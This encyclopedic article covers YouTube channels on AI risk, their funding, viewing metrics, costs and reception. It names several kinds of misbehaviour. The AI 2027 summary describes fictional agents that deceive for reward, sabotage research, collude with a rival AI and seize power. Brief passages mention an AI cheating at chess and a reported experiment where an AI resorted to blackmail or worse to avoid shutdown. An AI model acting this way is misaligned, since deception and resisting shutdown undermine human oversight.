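# AI risk YouTube channels launched by safety organizations and funded creators, 2024–2026

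## How these channels came about, 2024 to mid-2025

On AI risk YouTube channels, presenters warn a general audience that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Individual presenters such as Rob Miles had explained the subject on YouTube for years. From 2024 on, nonprofits and donors began to pay for camera crews, editors and composers, and sometimes for advertising. The best-known resulting channels are AI in Context, which the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours launched in July 2025, and Species | Documenting AGI, which Drew Spartz makes independently. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many of the funders and makers come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

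The AI risk channels make advocacy videos, meant to change what viewers believe or do. They combine money from institutions or donors with professional production and a mass audience. Many other YouTube videos have only one or two of these features. A university lecture on AI risk has institutional money but few viewers, while a big technology channel has the audience and the production quality but is funded by advertising. Donors who pay for advocacy do not get their money back, so they have to ask how much an hour of a viewer's attention is worth to them, a question that came up with the very first videos.

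Most of these videos argue that people could lose control of advanced AI. AI companies train a modern system on large amounts of data rather than programming its behavior line by line, and even its developers only partly understand how it works. As long as people are more capable than the system, they can correct it or switch it off when it does something unintended. But several companies are trying to build AGI and then superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. If such a system pursued a goal its developers did not intend, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not achieve the goal once it was off, and it might be capable enough to succeed. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the long article behind its first AI video, 80,000 Hours calls risks of this kind existential because they could cause human extinction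 or "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity". The organization says in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that it has been warning about them since 2016, years before ChatGPT. Other specialists reject the argument, including Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

### How YouTube finds viewers for a video

Each time somebody opens YouTube, its software picks a small set of videos for that person, rather than sending every new video to all of a channel's subscribers. According to YouTube, the home page relies mainly on what the person has watched before, and the "Up next" list relies mainly on the video now playing. The software also uses the habits of similar people. If many viewers of video A went on to watch video B, it will probably offer B to a new viewer of A. YouTube compares this to "automated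 word-of-mouth on a massive scale". People can therefore come across a channel's videos without having heard of the channel.

A viewer first sees a video's thumbnail, the small still picture above the title. YouTube counts one impression when at least half of the thumbnail is on the screen for at least a second. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a viewing. According to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*, half of all channels and videos have a rate between 2% and 10%. The rate tends to fall when a video does well, because the first impressions go to people who already like the channel and later ones go to people who have no loyalty to it. A low rate on a video with millions of impressions may therefore be a better sign than a high rate on a video that only fans have seen.

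Average view duration measures how much of a video people watch, on average, after they click on it. Video makers quote it in minutes or as a share of the video's length, which some call "retention". Someone who leaves a 40-minute documentary after ten minutes has watched only a quarter of it, but has still watched for longer than someone who finishes a five-minute clip. YouTube tells creators that the share matters more for short videos and the minutes matter more for long ones. Average view duration is also a check on misleading thumbnails. If a lurid thumbnail draws many clicks but viewers leave at once, YouTube's software offers the video to fewer people. Likes, dislikes and survey answers give a rough measure of whether viewers were glad they watched. YouTube calls this "satisfaction", and uses "appeal" for clicks and "engagement" for time spent watching.

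YouTube's recommendation system relies mostly on how each video performs with the people who see it, so a channel's first upload can reach millions. It also means that hardly anybody may watch a new video from a channel with 200,000 subscribers, many of whom may no longer return.

As a result, views on YouTube are very unevenly distributed. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst drew a random sample of YouTube videos. Only 13% had more than 1,000 views, and the top sixteen drew more than half of all views in the sample, according to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023). Ethan Zuckerman, one of the researchers, gives the median as 39 views in *How big is YouTube?* and adds that YouTube tends to recommend videos that already have at least 10,000. The sample includes homework assignments, recorded Zoom meetings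 and other videos not meant for a broad audience, so it probably overstates the odds against a professional. But the pattern holds among professionals too. Pew Research Center (2019) found that, among videos posted in one week by channels with at least 250,000 subscribers, the most-viewed 10% took 79% of the views. A donor who pays for a single video therefore probably has only a small chance of reaching a large audience, though production quality and choice of subject may improve the odds.

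Views are the number that makers quote most often, but they are also the weakest measure. YouTube counts a view from the moment a video starts to play, and it has changed how it counts views on Shorts (its short vertical videos) and views that come from advertisements, so totals from different years are not quite comparable. Watch time, the total time that all viewers spent on a video, is more reliable. It equals views × length × average share watched. It can also be measured in viewer-minutes, each of which is one minute of video watched by one person.

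### What pays for a video

Advertising pays a video's maker after publication, roughly in proportion to the attention the video gets. Advertisers buy ad showings by the thousand, and the price per thousand is called the CPM. YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics* gives the example of a video with 5,000 views, of which 1,500 include ads, some of them two. The advertiser pays $7 for 2,000 ad showings, so the CPM is $3.50. The maker gets much less than $3.50 per thousand views, because most of the views carried no ad and YouTube passes on 55% of net ad revenue for ordinary videos (for Shorts, 45% of the money it allocates to the creator from a common pool). If the 55% applied to the whole $7, the maker would get $3.85, or 77 cents per thousand views. These prices are only illustrative, and real ones vary a good deal with the season and the viewers' country, but the example shows why income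 doesn't match the CPM when people take it to mean "what advertisers pay per thousand views".

A small show on AI risk earns little from advertising. Doom Debates, a debate show about extinction from AI, appealed for money on Manifund, a website where donors choose charitable projects to fund. The appeal, *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, reports that viewers had donated more than $250,000 since the show began, while YouTube ads brought in about $5,000 a year.

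Donors usually award grants on the strength of a proposal, and unlike advertising revenue, the money does not depend on whether anybody watches. Recipients can therefore cover subjects with little commercial appeal, but they also lose no grant money if their videos are dull. In a sponsorship, an outside organization pays an independent creator to make a video, or a segment of one, and so reaches the creator's existing audience. That money goes directly to the creator and mostly does not appear in YouTube's revenue statistics.

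### Two explainers from 80,000 Hours

For years, 80,000 Hours had published "problem profiles", long web articles that each argue for the importance of one global problem. In 2024 it turned two of them, one on AI and one on catastrophic pandemics, into videos of about ten minutes. Both were online by 4 October 2024. Phoebe Brooks, a writer and director, came up with the concept for each video, wrote a script from the web article, and revised it with 80,000 Hours staff and outside experts. She then hired and managed contractors for filming and post-production. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the organization's podcast, read the narration. For the AI video, Brooks and her team built a miniature city out of circuit boards and filmed it with macro lenses to make it look large.

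80,000 Hours had four kinds of viewer in mind: people who had never heard of these problems, people who had heard of them but had not made time for a long essay, people who knew the problems but not the organization, and people who knew both and wanted something short to send to a friend.

80,000 Hours said that buying one more hour of a new person's attention through advertising cost about a hundred times less for its videos than for its articles. The advantage fell to about ten times after including the cost of producing the videos, since the articles already existed. Much of the videos' audience came through advertising. When the AI video had 1.1 million views, it had about 500 likes and 50 comments, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, wrote that the gap made him suspicious. A staff member confirmed that the organization had run "a bunch of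 ads". She argued that far fewer people would otherwise have seen the videos, and that growth without ads favors exciting topics and regular uploads, neither of which 80,000 Hours wanted to commit to.

It is less clear how much of the video those million people watched. In the same exchange, the staff member said that the average view duration of the AI video was 58.7% and that a quarter of viewers had seen all of it. In December 2025 the organization gave much lower averages of 23.3% for the AI video and 34.8% for the one on pandemics. For 1.1 million views of a ten-minute video, the two AI figures imply about 108,000 or 43,000 hours of watch time. The drop may be due to more advertising in the meantime, though this is a guess. Ads reach people who did not pick the video, and the staff member had said that viewers from other ad platforms stayed for much less of it. Even the lower total is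 a large audience for a ten-minute summary of a philosophical argument, but 80,000 Hours mostly bought that audience, so it is little evidence of how widely YouTube's own recommendations would have spread the video.

### A documentary about a California bill

Michaël Trazzi's film grew out of SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, both chambers passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In *Finishing The SB-1047 Documentary*, an appeal dated 28 October 2024, Trazzi (2024) promised a one-hour film that would serve as a reference on the bill and give a balanced account of its supporters and opponents. He asked for $35,000 to finish it in ten weeks, or $55,000 to finish it faster.

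The finished film runs 30 minutes, according to Trazzi's *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary* (2025). It came out on YouTube on 5 May 2025 and cost $157,000. It took 27 weeks to make, while the faster plan had allowed six. Trazzi describes the overrun in Manifund's *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem*. The project received about $143,000: $119,000 through the Manifund appeal, $20,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and $4,000 that a donor had first granted to another of his projects. The biggest expense was editing, with four editors over five months, followed by motion graphics, then music and sound, including an original score. His own pay was about 9% of the total.

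Some of the delay was bad luck, such as the Los Angeles wildfires, which affected his main editor in January. More of it came from raising money in pieces, so he could not hire a full team until February. He had also rushed a rough cut for a screening at The Curve, an AI conference, in software that the later team did not use, so much of that work had to be redone. The finished film sat for most of April while he waited for newspapers and magazines. The New York Times' short-documentary series and Wired both showed interest, he writes, but the content did not fit their publication policies.

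The film drew 20,000 views on YouTube, and viewers watched an average of 25% of its 30 minutes. That comes to 2,500 hours, which matches the total Trazzi reports, at a cost of about $63 per hour watched. This figure excludes another 100,000 views on X, for which he gives no watch time. The YouTube audience was small for the film's cost, but a film about a state bill might justify its price if a few dozen of its viewers write laws. Trazzi was in talks about a showing at the UK Parliament and wanted to send the film to legislators.

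He blamed distribution more than craft. He thought that people do not go to YouTube expecting a film, and that the opening assumed viewers already knew what AI safety was and why anyone would regulate AI. Next time, he would settle distribution before filming and spend more on marketing. Donors remained interested in AI safety videos, which Chen and Abramovitch count among Manifund's most popular projects in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*

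### For Humanity and the AI Risk Network

John Sherman was an investigative television reporter until 2010, won a Peabody Award, and then ran Storyfarm, a video agency near Baltimore. In late 2023, alarmed by what he had read about extinction from AI, he started For Humanity, an interview podcast for people with no technical background. In an appeal on Manifund, he and his co-founder Louis Berman reported raising about $30,000 in twelve months, mostly from listeners and subscribers. They wanted more money solely for ads on Google and YouTube, and aimed for over a million subscribers within six to nine months.

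Sherman made Shorts that opened with an unrelated life tip or surprising fact and ended with a brief warning about AGI. He called this "stealth-style messaging" and claimed that some of the Shorts turned 20% to 30% of their viewers into subscribers. That would be an extraordinary rate, and it is unclear what those people thought they were subscribing to. He also gave two different subscriber counts in the appeal, more than 100,000 in one paragraph and more than 50,000 in another, perhaps because he updated only part of the text.

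The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale AI risks, hired Sherman in May 2025 to lead its public outreach. According to the Center's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, his channel had over 150,000 subscribers, and he was to build a network of new podcasts with the Center's support, alongside video ads and work with influencers. The job seems to have ended quickly. *dirk's quick takes* relays a tweet in which Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, said the Center dismissed Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood the danger. This account is second-hand and comes from people who took Sherman's side.

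The network went ahead anyway. *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode*, a call for volunteers, gave 16 July 2025 as the date when For Humanity's channel, which by then had over 200,000 subscribers, would become The AI Risk Network. Its planned shows included Unsafe Mode for parents and Last Laugh with comedians. The scale of its budget had also changed. In Manifund's *Amplifying AI Extinction Risk Awareness Before It's Too Late*, the network reports about $199,000 in funding to date, including $160,000 from the Center for AI Safety. Its running costs were about $50,000 a month, so the total would have covered about four months.

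A commenter on that appeal noticed many views but very few likes, as the forum reader had with 80,000 Hours, and asked whether the team had bought the views. Lindsay Langenhoven replied for the network that engagement ratios vary and that the team had "recently prioritized reach". She did not mention advertising, though Sherman's earlier appeal had asked for money to fund it. Paying YouTube to show a video to real people is legitimate and differs from buying fake views, but it makes subscriber and view counts poor evidence that the public likes a show. The AI Risk Network's podcast, *For Humanity*, continued and had reached 141 episodes by 25 September 2026.

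### Why they turned to video

The organizations gave different reasons, depending on what they wanted from viewers. The Center for AI Safety and Sherman had a political purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the public deserved to know about superintelligence and to "have a say in the matter", and Sherman wanted people to discuss the subject at home. His network later said that an informed public would press politicians to regulate. A campaign for public pressure needed to reach people who would never read the papers and briefings already available to researchers and officials.

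80,000 Hours turned to video because it suspected that many people who would value its large stock of written research could not get through it in that form. It expected video to be more accessible, more fun and cheaper to promote. The hundredfold saving was per hour of attention, and the case for video did not rest on evidence that viewers changed their minds or their careers. In 2024 the organization thought it only "somewhat likely" that it would produce videos regularly, and it wondered whether it should be making vertical clips for TikTok instead.

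By July 2025, 80,000 Hours had decided to make video. Introducing its new video program, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd wrote that the organization had talked about the world's most pressing problems for over a decade in newsletters, articles and "many extremely lengthy podcasts", but that "today's world calls for video". They thought many thoughtful people had been following AI from a distance since ChatGPT without settling on a view, and they wanted to help those people make sense of it before someone else persuaded them that it was all hype. They called the two explainers "initial experiments" and kept them separate from the new program. They had also come to doubt the explainer format. A video on why AI might pose an existential risk, like the 2024 explainer, probably works best on viewers who already trust its makers, and a new channel has no such viewers, so they looked for a story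 to tell instead.

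## The launch of AI in Context with the AI 2027 video, July 2025

On 9 July 2025, AI in Context released Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025), a film of a scenario already well known among people who follow AI. The scenario, *AI 2027*, is a month-by-month account of how a company might build superintelligence and lose control of it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI over concerns about the company, and wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The filmmakers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, according to Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*. By December 2025, the film had 8.9 million views.

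### The team and its aims

Chana Messinger was the executive producer. Aric Floyd, a former actor, presented the film and wrote it with Phoebe Brooks, who has a background in film and had made the two explainers of 2024. Brooks also directed and produced it, and she shared the editing, graphics and animation with Sam Watkins and Daniel Recinto. These credits come from the film's YouTube description, copied in Video Highlight's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. The makers also thank Kokotajlo, Lifland and several YouTubers who had covered AI, including Rob Miles and Drew Spartz, in the description.

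On 80,000 Hours' *Our videos* page, Floyd tells viewers, "AI is now everyone's problem. Let me catch you up." When they announced the channel, Messinger and Floyd said they wanted to "inform, entertain, and energize" with long videos on YouTube and short ones on Instagram and TikTok. They hoped the first film would leave viewers thinking that superintelligence is plausible, might come soon, might determine much of what happens in the coming decades, and is not on track to go well.

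### What happens in AI 2027

To avoid singling out a real company, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* uses a fictional one called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks for a user rather than only answer questions. It trains each early agent with far more computing power than the one before. *AI 2027* estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). OpenBrain's Agent-0 takes 10²⁷, and the data centers OpenBrain is building in late 2025 will allow 10²⁸.

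OpenBrain designs Agent-1 mainly to do AI research. By 2026 Agent-1 speeds up the company's research by 50%, so the next agent arrives sooner and speeds it up further. By mid-2027 OpenBrain has automated most of its research and works at ten times its earlier pace, according to a summary of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The rest of the plot depends on this feedback loop, which takes OpenBrain from an unreliable assistant to superintelligence in about two years.

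The agents also become harder to trust. OpenBrain trains them by rewarding good behavior, but they may learn some other goal that produces the same behavior. Agent-2 mostly shares OpenBrain's goals, though it flatters people. Agent-3 learns to deceive people for reward. It no longer reasons in English, so when the safety team sees fewer lies, the team cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-4's misalignment is more dangerous because it knows its goals differ from OpenBrain's and works against the company. OpenBrain has Agent-4 build Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

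Meanwhile, Chinese spies have stolen Agent-2, and China is only two months behind when the safety team finds inconclusive evidence against Agent-4. A committee of ten executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, which now does nearly all of OpenBrain's research. AI 2027 gives a separate ending for each choice.

In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust with profitable products and cures for diseases, then spreads through the government and the military. It secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned. The two systems stoke the arms race so that people hand them more power, then arrange a peace treaty under which a single jointly designed AI replaces them both. That AI takes over the Earth's resources, and humanity eventually goes extinct because people are in the way.

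In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to stop. Outside researchers help prove that Agent-4 has been sabotaging the work, and OpenBrain shuts it down and gives up much of its lead. The company then builds a series of systems that reason only in English, so people can check them. These lead to an aligned superintelligence, a real treaty with China, and an end to poverty. The ten committee members still control the AI, which gives them control over most of the future.

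The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, choosing the continuation they found most plausible at each step, while the slowdown ending needed more luck. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, called the race the only realistic path and thought the slowdown depended on "wildly optimistic miracles". In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI progress, found the writing "undeniably vivid" and compared it to a thriller.

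The title is also easy to misread. The authors argued that 2027 was plausible, but none of them gave it as their median forecast, the year by which they thought the decisive events were as likely as not to have happened. Kokotajlo later moved his median to 2028, and the filmmakers linked to his announcement in the YouTube description.

### Turning the report into a film

The film runs about 34 minutes, and the story takes up roughly two thirds of it. Floyd opens with the claim in *AI 2027* that superhuman AI will matter more over the next decade than the industrial revolution did. He then spends most of the first minute on reasons to take the report seriously. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo had predicted chatbots, training runs costing $100 million and export controls on AI chips. Vice President JD Vance appears in a clip saying that he has read the report. Floyd then tells viewers that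 the story ends in human extinction "unless we make different choices", as transcribed in Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*.

Brooks and Floyd kept almost all of the plot, including all the agents, the theft, the leak to the press and both votes. They left out most of the supporting research. AI 2027 was published with five research appendices and the code for its simulations, but Floyd never explains how its authors arrived at their dates. To show computing power, he puts blocks on a table, a few for GPT-3 and more for GPT-4, and admits that he does not have enough for Agent-0. He says Agent-0 used 100 times as much computing power as GPT-4. The figure in AI 2027 is 50, though the difference does not affect the story.

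Four short "sidebars" interrupt the plot for a total of about five minutes. In one, Floyd compares the feedback loop to March 2020, when people who had read that Covid cases were doubling every few days were still shocked by the totals. Another lasts 22 seconds and lists real cases of AI systems cheating, such as one that hacked a computer to win at chess. The longest explains how misalignment arises, using the example of a job applicant who talks about loving the company but mostly wants to get paid.

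The biggest change is in how the film treats the vote. Floyd stops the story and asks viewers to pause the video and decide what they would do if they sat on the committee. The film then spends four minutes on the race ending and less than two and a half on the slowdown ending. Floyd dwells on the final AI's indifference to people, and says that humanity dies out for the same reason people killed chimpanzees to build Kinshasa.

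After both endings, Floyd says that events are very unlikely to go exactly this way and plays clips of people who doubt parts of the scenario. One thinks the slowdown makes alignment look far too easy, and another thinks the public would never accept either ending. A third has heard for over a decade that AGI is just around the corner and expects it to take at least another decade. A fourth guesses 2031. Floyd then gives his own conclusions: AGI could come soon, nobody should expect to be ready for it, and it will affect jobs, politics and power as well as technology.

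He asks viewers only to argue about the scenario in the comments, talk to friends and family, and send the film to a skeptical friend or a member of Congress. The description links to 80,000 Hours' career advice and job board, a two-hour course, a training program for researchers, a tool for writing to American or British legislators, and advice on preparing one's family. In December Messinger wrote that the team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but was not sure what, which may be why the list is so varied.

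### Nine weeks of production

The film took about nine weeks. The team had its subject from the start, so it spent three to four weeks on the outline and script, three days on the main shoot, and four and a half weeks from the end of shooting to launch. 80,000 Hours staff, outside volunteers and technical advisers commented on drafts. Messinger calls scripting the biggest bottleneck. Last-minute script changes meant the team had to reshoot some scenes and add voiceover.

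The team rented a studio in London for the shoot and hired a professional crew, including a director of photography, a lighting chief and a sound operator. The crew used cinema cameras. The team recorded interviews separately, often by video call. Messinger says the cinematic look was "kind of a lucky accident". The team had meant to make something closer to the explainers of the news site Vox, but its director came from film and its presenter used to act.

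Editing took many rounds, and a typical round drew more than 200 comments, on anything from the pace of a cut to whether to reshoot a scene. The editors kept separate versions for internal feedback, graphics and outside reviewers. Before launch, the team also had to get sign-off from technical advisers and prepare a web page, a newsletter and short versions of the video for other platforms.

For days and weeks after the film came out, the team kept replacing its weaker thumbnails and titles, using a YouTube feature that shows different versions to different viewers and compares the results. Messinger calls this "crucial". She now prefers to launch on a Wednesday, as this film did, so that staff have a few working days to make changes before the weekend.

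### What the film cost

80,000 Hours has given two totals for the film's cost. In September 2025, Floyd told Abramovitch, for *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), that the organization had spent $50,750 on the film and about $75,200 on staff time, a total of $126,000. In December, Messinger put the total at around $160,000, counting about $50,000 in direct costs and about 450 hours of staff time.

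The direct costs match, so the difference comes from how staff time is priced. If both totals cover the same 450 hours, an hour works out to about $167 in the September figure and $244 in the December one. The lower figure seems to be based on salaries. Messinger says only that hers depends on assumptions about how to count staff time, so it may include office costs or the value of other work the staff could have done. Since 450 hours over nine weeks is only a little more than one full-time job, contractors must have done much of the work.

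Viewers had spent about 1.4 million hours on the film by December. At $160,000, it cost 11 cents per hour watched, or 9 cents using the September total. Trazzi's documentary on the California bill had cost about $63 per hour.

Nobody could have planned on a cost of 11 cents per hour of viewing. With the audience the team expected and the same average time per view, an hour would have cost between $20 and $68. With only 15,000 views, the film would have cost slightly more per hour than Trazzi's. 80,000 Hours approved the budget for a film that might well have drawn only a few thousand hours of viewing, and the final cost per hour was low almost entirely because of how widely YouTube distributed it.

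### Who watched, and for how long

The film had 178,000 views by its third day. It passed 10 million around the beginning of March 2026, when Messinger and Floyd (2026) wrote in *New Video* that it had "recently crossed" that mark.

The December figures suggest that viewers chose to watch the film. About 363,000 people had liked it, or 4% of views, compared with less than 0.05% for the heavily advertised AI explainer of 2024. The new film also had about 35,000 comments and brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers. Likes made up 97.3% of all likes and dislikes, although more than nine in ten viewers clicked neither.

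The average view covered 29% of the film. Messinger had asked Claude, an AI model, what to expect, and got the answer that 40% to 50% was solid for long videos, which she thought sounded far too high. The result looks better in minutes. The 1.4 million hours of watch time, divided by 8.9 million views, average about nine and a half minutes per view, almost the full length of one of the 2024 explainers.

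The average view lasted nine and a half minutes. The committee scene starts at about 18 minutes, the experts' doubts after 26, and the section on what to do after 31. Viewing times varied, so the average does not give the share of viewers who saw those parts, but it suggests that many got the story of a dangerous race without Floyd's reservations about it.

Messinger reports good feedback from two people the team especially wanted to reach: Yoshua Bengio, the world's most cited computer scientist, and a former producer at Veritasium, a large science channel. A commenter on the launch announcement who had already read *AI 2027* found the film more moving. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a presenter says that the wide coverage of the scenario, including this film, "definitely shifted the vibes" about AI that year, but he works for the organization that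 made the film and gives no measurement. Messinger wrote that the team had no good data on who was watching or whether the film changed what viewers did.

### Why it spread

Messinger lists more than a dozen likely reasons for the film's success, including the subject, the story, the look of the film, Floyd's presenting, the opening, the respected researchers and the work on thumbnails. These are hard to separate with one film, but other people made videos about the same scenario. The BBC World Service's video did far better than is usual for the BBC, and the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan's did 8.1 times as well as her average. A broadcaster, an independent creator and a new channel from a nonprofit all had unusual success with *AI 2027*, so the subject probably explains a good deal. However, Messinger picked these two examples because they did well, so the comparison may leave out videos on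 the scenario that hardly anybody watched.

The first film's subject explains only part of its success. AI in Context's next film, about a chatbot that began praising Hitler, had the same presenter and director and reached 2.7 million views by December. It had been out for three months less than the first, but it started with the subscribers the first had brought in. Even so, its success suggests that the team would have had a large audience without *AI 2027*, perhaps a third the size of the first film's.

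80,000 Hours also had an advantage that few new channels have, a newsletter with more than 500,000 subscribers. It sent them the film with a recommendation from 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025). The newsletter directly accounted for at most 4% of the film's traffic, or roughly 350,000 views, since that figure covers everything from outside YouTube, including group chats and social media. Its indirect effect may have been larger, because YouTube's software needs some first viewers before it can find similar people.

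According to Messinger, the film's click-through rate also rose as it spread, though such rates normally fall. The people YouTube showed it to later were more likely to click than the early audience, many of whom had come from the newsletter. Better thumbnails may explain part of the rise, since the team was replacing them at the same time. Either way, the newsletter probably couldn't have brought the film millions of viewers if people hadn't wanted to watch it.

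### Objections to the film

Matt Reardon wrote a critique of the film, and according to Messinger, his main complaint was that it does not make an argument. Messinger and Floyd had said that a story needs less trust from viewers than an explanation of existential risk does. A reader of the launch announcement thought the opposite, because viewers can examine an abstract argument for themselves if the presenter states the assumptions, but they have to take a set of specific predictions largely on faith.

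This criticism has some merit. Floyd explains why an AI might end up with the wrong goals, but the later steps, such as Agent-5 talking the committee into giving it more power, happen because the plot requires them. A viewer can find each step believable and still have no idea how likely the whole sequence is. In March 2026, Messinger and Floyd partly conceded the point, writing that their first two films had been "circling around the central message", and they released a third to go through the whole argument.

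Another critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the film left out three caveats that any discussion of *AI 2027* should state up front. First, the forecast depends heavily on its authors' guesses. Second, some critics say its timelines model gives early dates almost regardless of the data. Third, the forecast relies on a chart from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have called it misguided to use that chart to predict what future AI will be able to do.

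All three objections are to the report, but they also apply to the film because Floyd vouches for the authors by citing their record and never describes their method, so viewers cannot tell which parts are data and which are judgment. In its newsletter, 80,000 Hours defended the report in general terms, saying it is worth taking seriously even for people who reject some of its claims because of the research, forecasters' views and dozens of war games behind it. This is a fair reason to make a film about the report, but it does not tell viewers how uncertain the dates are.

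The same critic also objected to how the film presents expert opinion, and here the case against it is stronger. After the clips of doubters, Floyd says that none of them question whether a "wild future" is coming, only when. He adds that reaching AGI does not seem to require any fundamental discovery. Yet in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, respondents' median dates for AGI were 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's. Floyd was describing what experts believed in July 2025, and he left out a view that many of them held. The respondents may still turn out to be wrong, and AI has advanced quickly since the surveys.

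Some YouTube commenters disliked that the film sets the United States against China. The rivalry comes from the scenario, in which Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's work and fear of China is the main reason to keep using Agent-4. Floyd says in the committee scene that this "isn't about any one country being evil", and both countries lose in the race ending, so it is odd to accuse the film of promoting a race. But it tells the story almost entirely from the American side, and an average viewer would stop watching shortly after the theft, long before the film shows the rivalry harming both countries.

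Others called the film alarmist. Late in the film, Floyd says the scenario is "not prophecy" but plausible enough to worry about. He is less careful in the opening, where he calls the report a month-by-month prediction and says it predicts extinction, although *AI 2027* has two endings and none of its authors had 2027 as a median forecast. Anecdotes from forum members were mixed. One member showed the film to acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom. Another worried that young viewers would feel dread and think they could do nothing. A third had avoided *AI 2027* for the sake of their mental health and said Floyd's manner helped them get through it.

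The most practical objection was about where the film sent viewers. In the week of the launch, an academic who works on AI governance followed the link to 80,000 Hours' careers page and then went to the job board, where three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, companies that are trying to build AGI. He guessed that tens of thousands of viewers, many of them young, might do the same, and argued that safety staff at such companies often end up helping to ship products. He suggested labeling these jobs as high-risk, or at least keeping them away from the top of the list in the week of a launch. Answering a similar complaint, an 80,000 Hours staff member said that the board excludes jobs that advance AI capabilities at the leading companies, but includes safety jobs there because the organization expects them to do good. He did not say whether viewers arriving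 from the film should see those jobs first.

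## Species: an independent documentary channel, 2024 to 2026

Drew Spartz runs and narrates Species | Documenting AGI, an independent channel that has income from advertising. His video on the *AI 2027* scenario came out by the end of June 2025, at least ten days before AI in Context released its film of the scenario. AI in Context thanked Spartz and other YouTubers when it released the film.

Spartz came to YouTube from Nonlinear, a small nonprofit that his brother Emerson had co-founded and mainly funded. Spartz wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he joined Nonlinear full-time in April 2022, and that its focus had alternated between AI safety and existential risk in general. Nonlinear funded other people's projects and started some of its own, including the Nonlinear Library, which turns forum posts into audio.

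Spartz probably began work on the channel in the second half of 2024. Chen and Abramovitch counted about a year of his time up to September 2025, and the channel's oldest videos date from January 2025 or earlier. Spartz wanted viewers to act on what they learned. He gave the example of Rob Miles, whom many people in AI safety credit with bringing them into the field.

In a comment on Manifund, Spartz wrote that it normally takes years to get anywhere on YouTube, and that a video 10% better than its competitors might get ten times as many views. If he is right, a small improvement in a title or script can add more views than an extra video.

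### From AI news to takeover stories

On 27 August 2025, Species had 73,400 subscribers and 15 videos, and its description was "AI news". The videos from the first three months of the year had between 16,000 and 79,000 views each. *Why Everyone Suddenly Believes in AGI by 2029*, from around April, had 670,000. Every later video had more than 200,000, except one that was three days old.

The *AI 2027* video had 2.86 million views, more than half of the total for the twelve videos with published counts and eleven times their median. At almost 38 minutes, it was also the longest on the channel, and a little longer than 80,000 Hours' film of the same scenario. Yoganathan's video on *AI 2027* had beaten her average by a similar factor, so Spartz's result is further evidence that the scenario itself drew viewers, though his audience had started growing before he covered it.

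The channel had 224,000 subscribers by the end of 2025 and more than 300,000 by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). It grew while Spartz was releasing videos less often. He released one every two or three weeks in the first eight months of 2025. Social Discovery's *Species*, a page of channel statistics, lists a later pace of one every 28 days and an average length of 18 minutes.

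Spartz also shifted from AI industry news toward stories. He had made three takeover scenarios by August 2025, including one about an army of self-replicating machines. In October he released *POV: What You Would See During an AI Takeover*, which had 2.4 million views within weeks. *The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War* followed in May 2026. He told video makers in Berkeley that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

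### The attempted murder video

Spartz's most-watched video, *It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown*, is about an experiment rather than a scenario. Social Discovery dates it to 1 October 2025. An Effective Altruism Forum member reported that a Species video, almost certainly this one, had reached 8 million views in three weeks. According to Spartz, it had 10 million by April 2026. AI in Context's *AI 2027* film took five months to reach 8.9 million.

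Spartz told the Berkeley audience that the video flopped at first, when its title had the word "blackmail", and took off after he changed the word to "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. No one can know how the video would have done under the old title with more time, but a large effect is plausible because most of what viewers saw before they clicked was the title and thumbnail.

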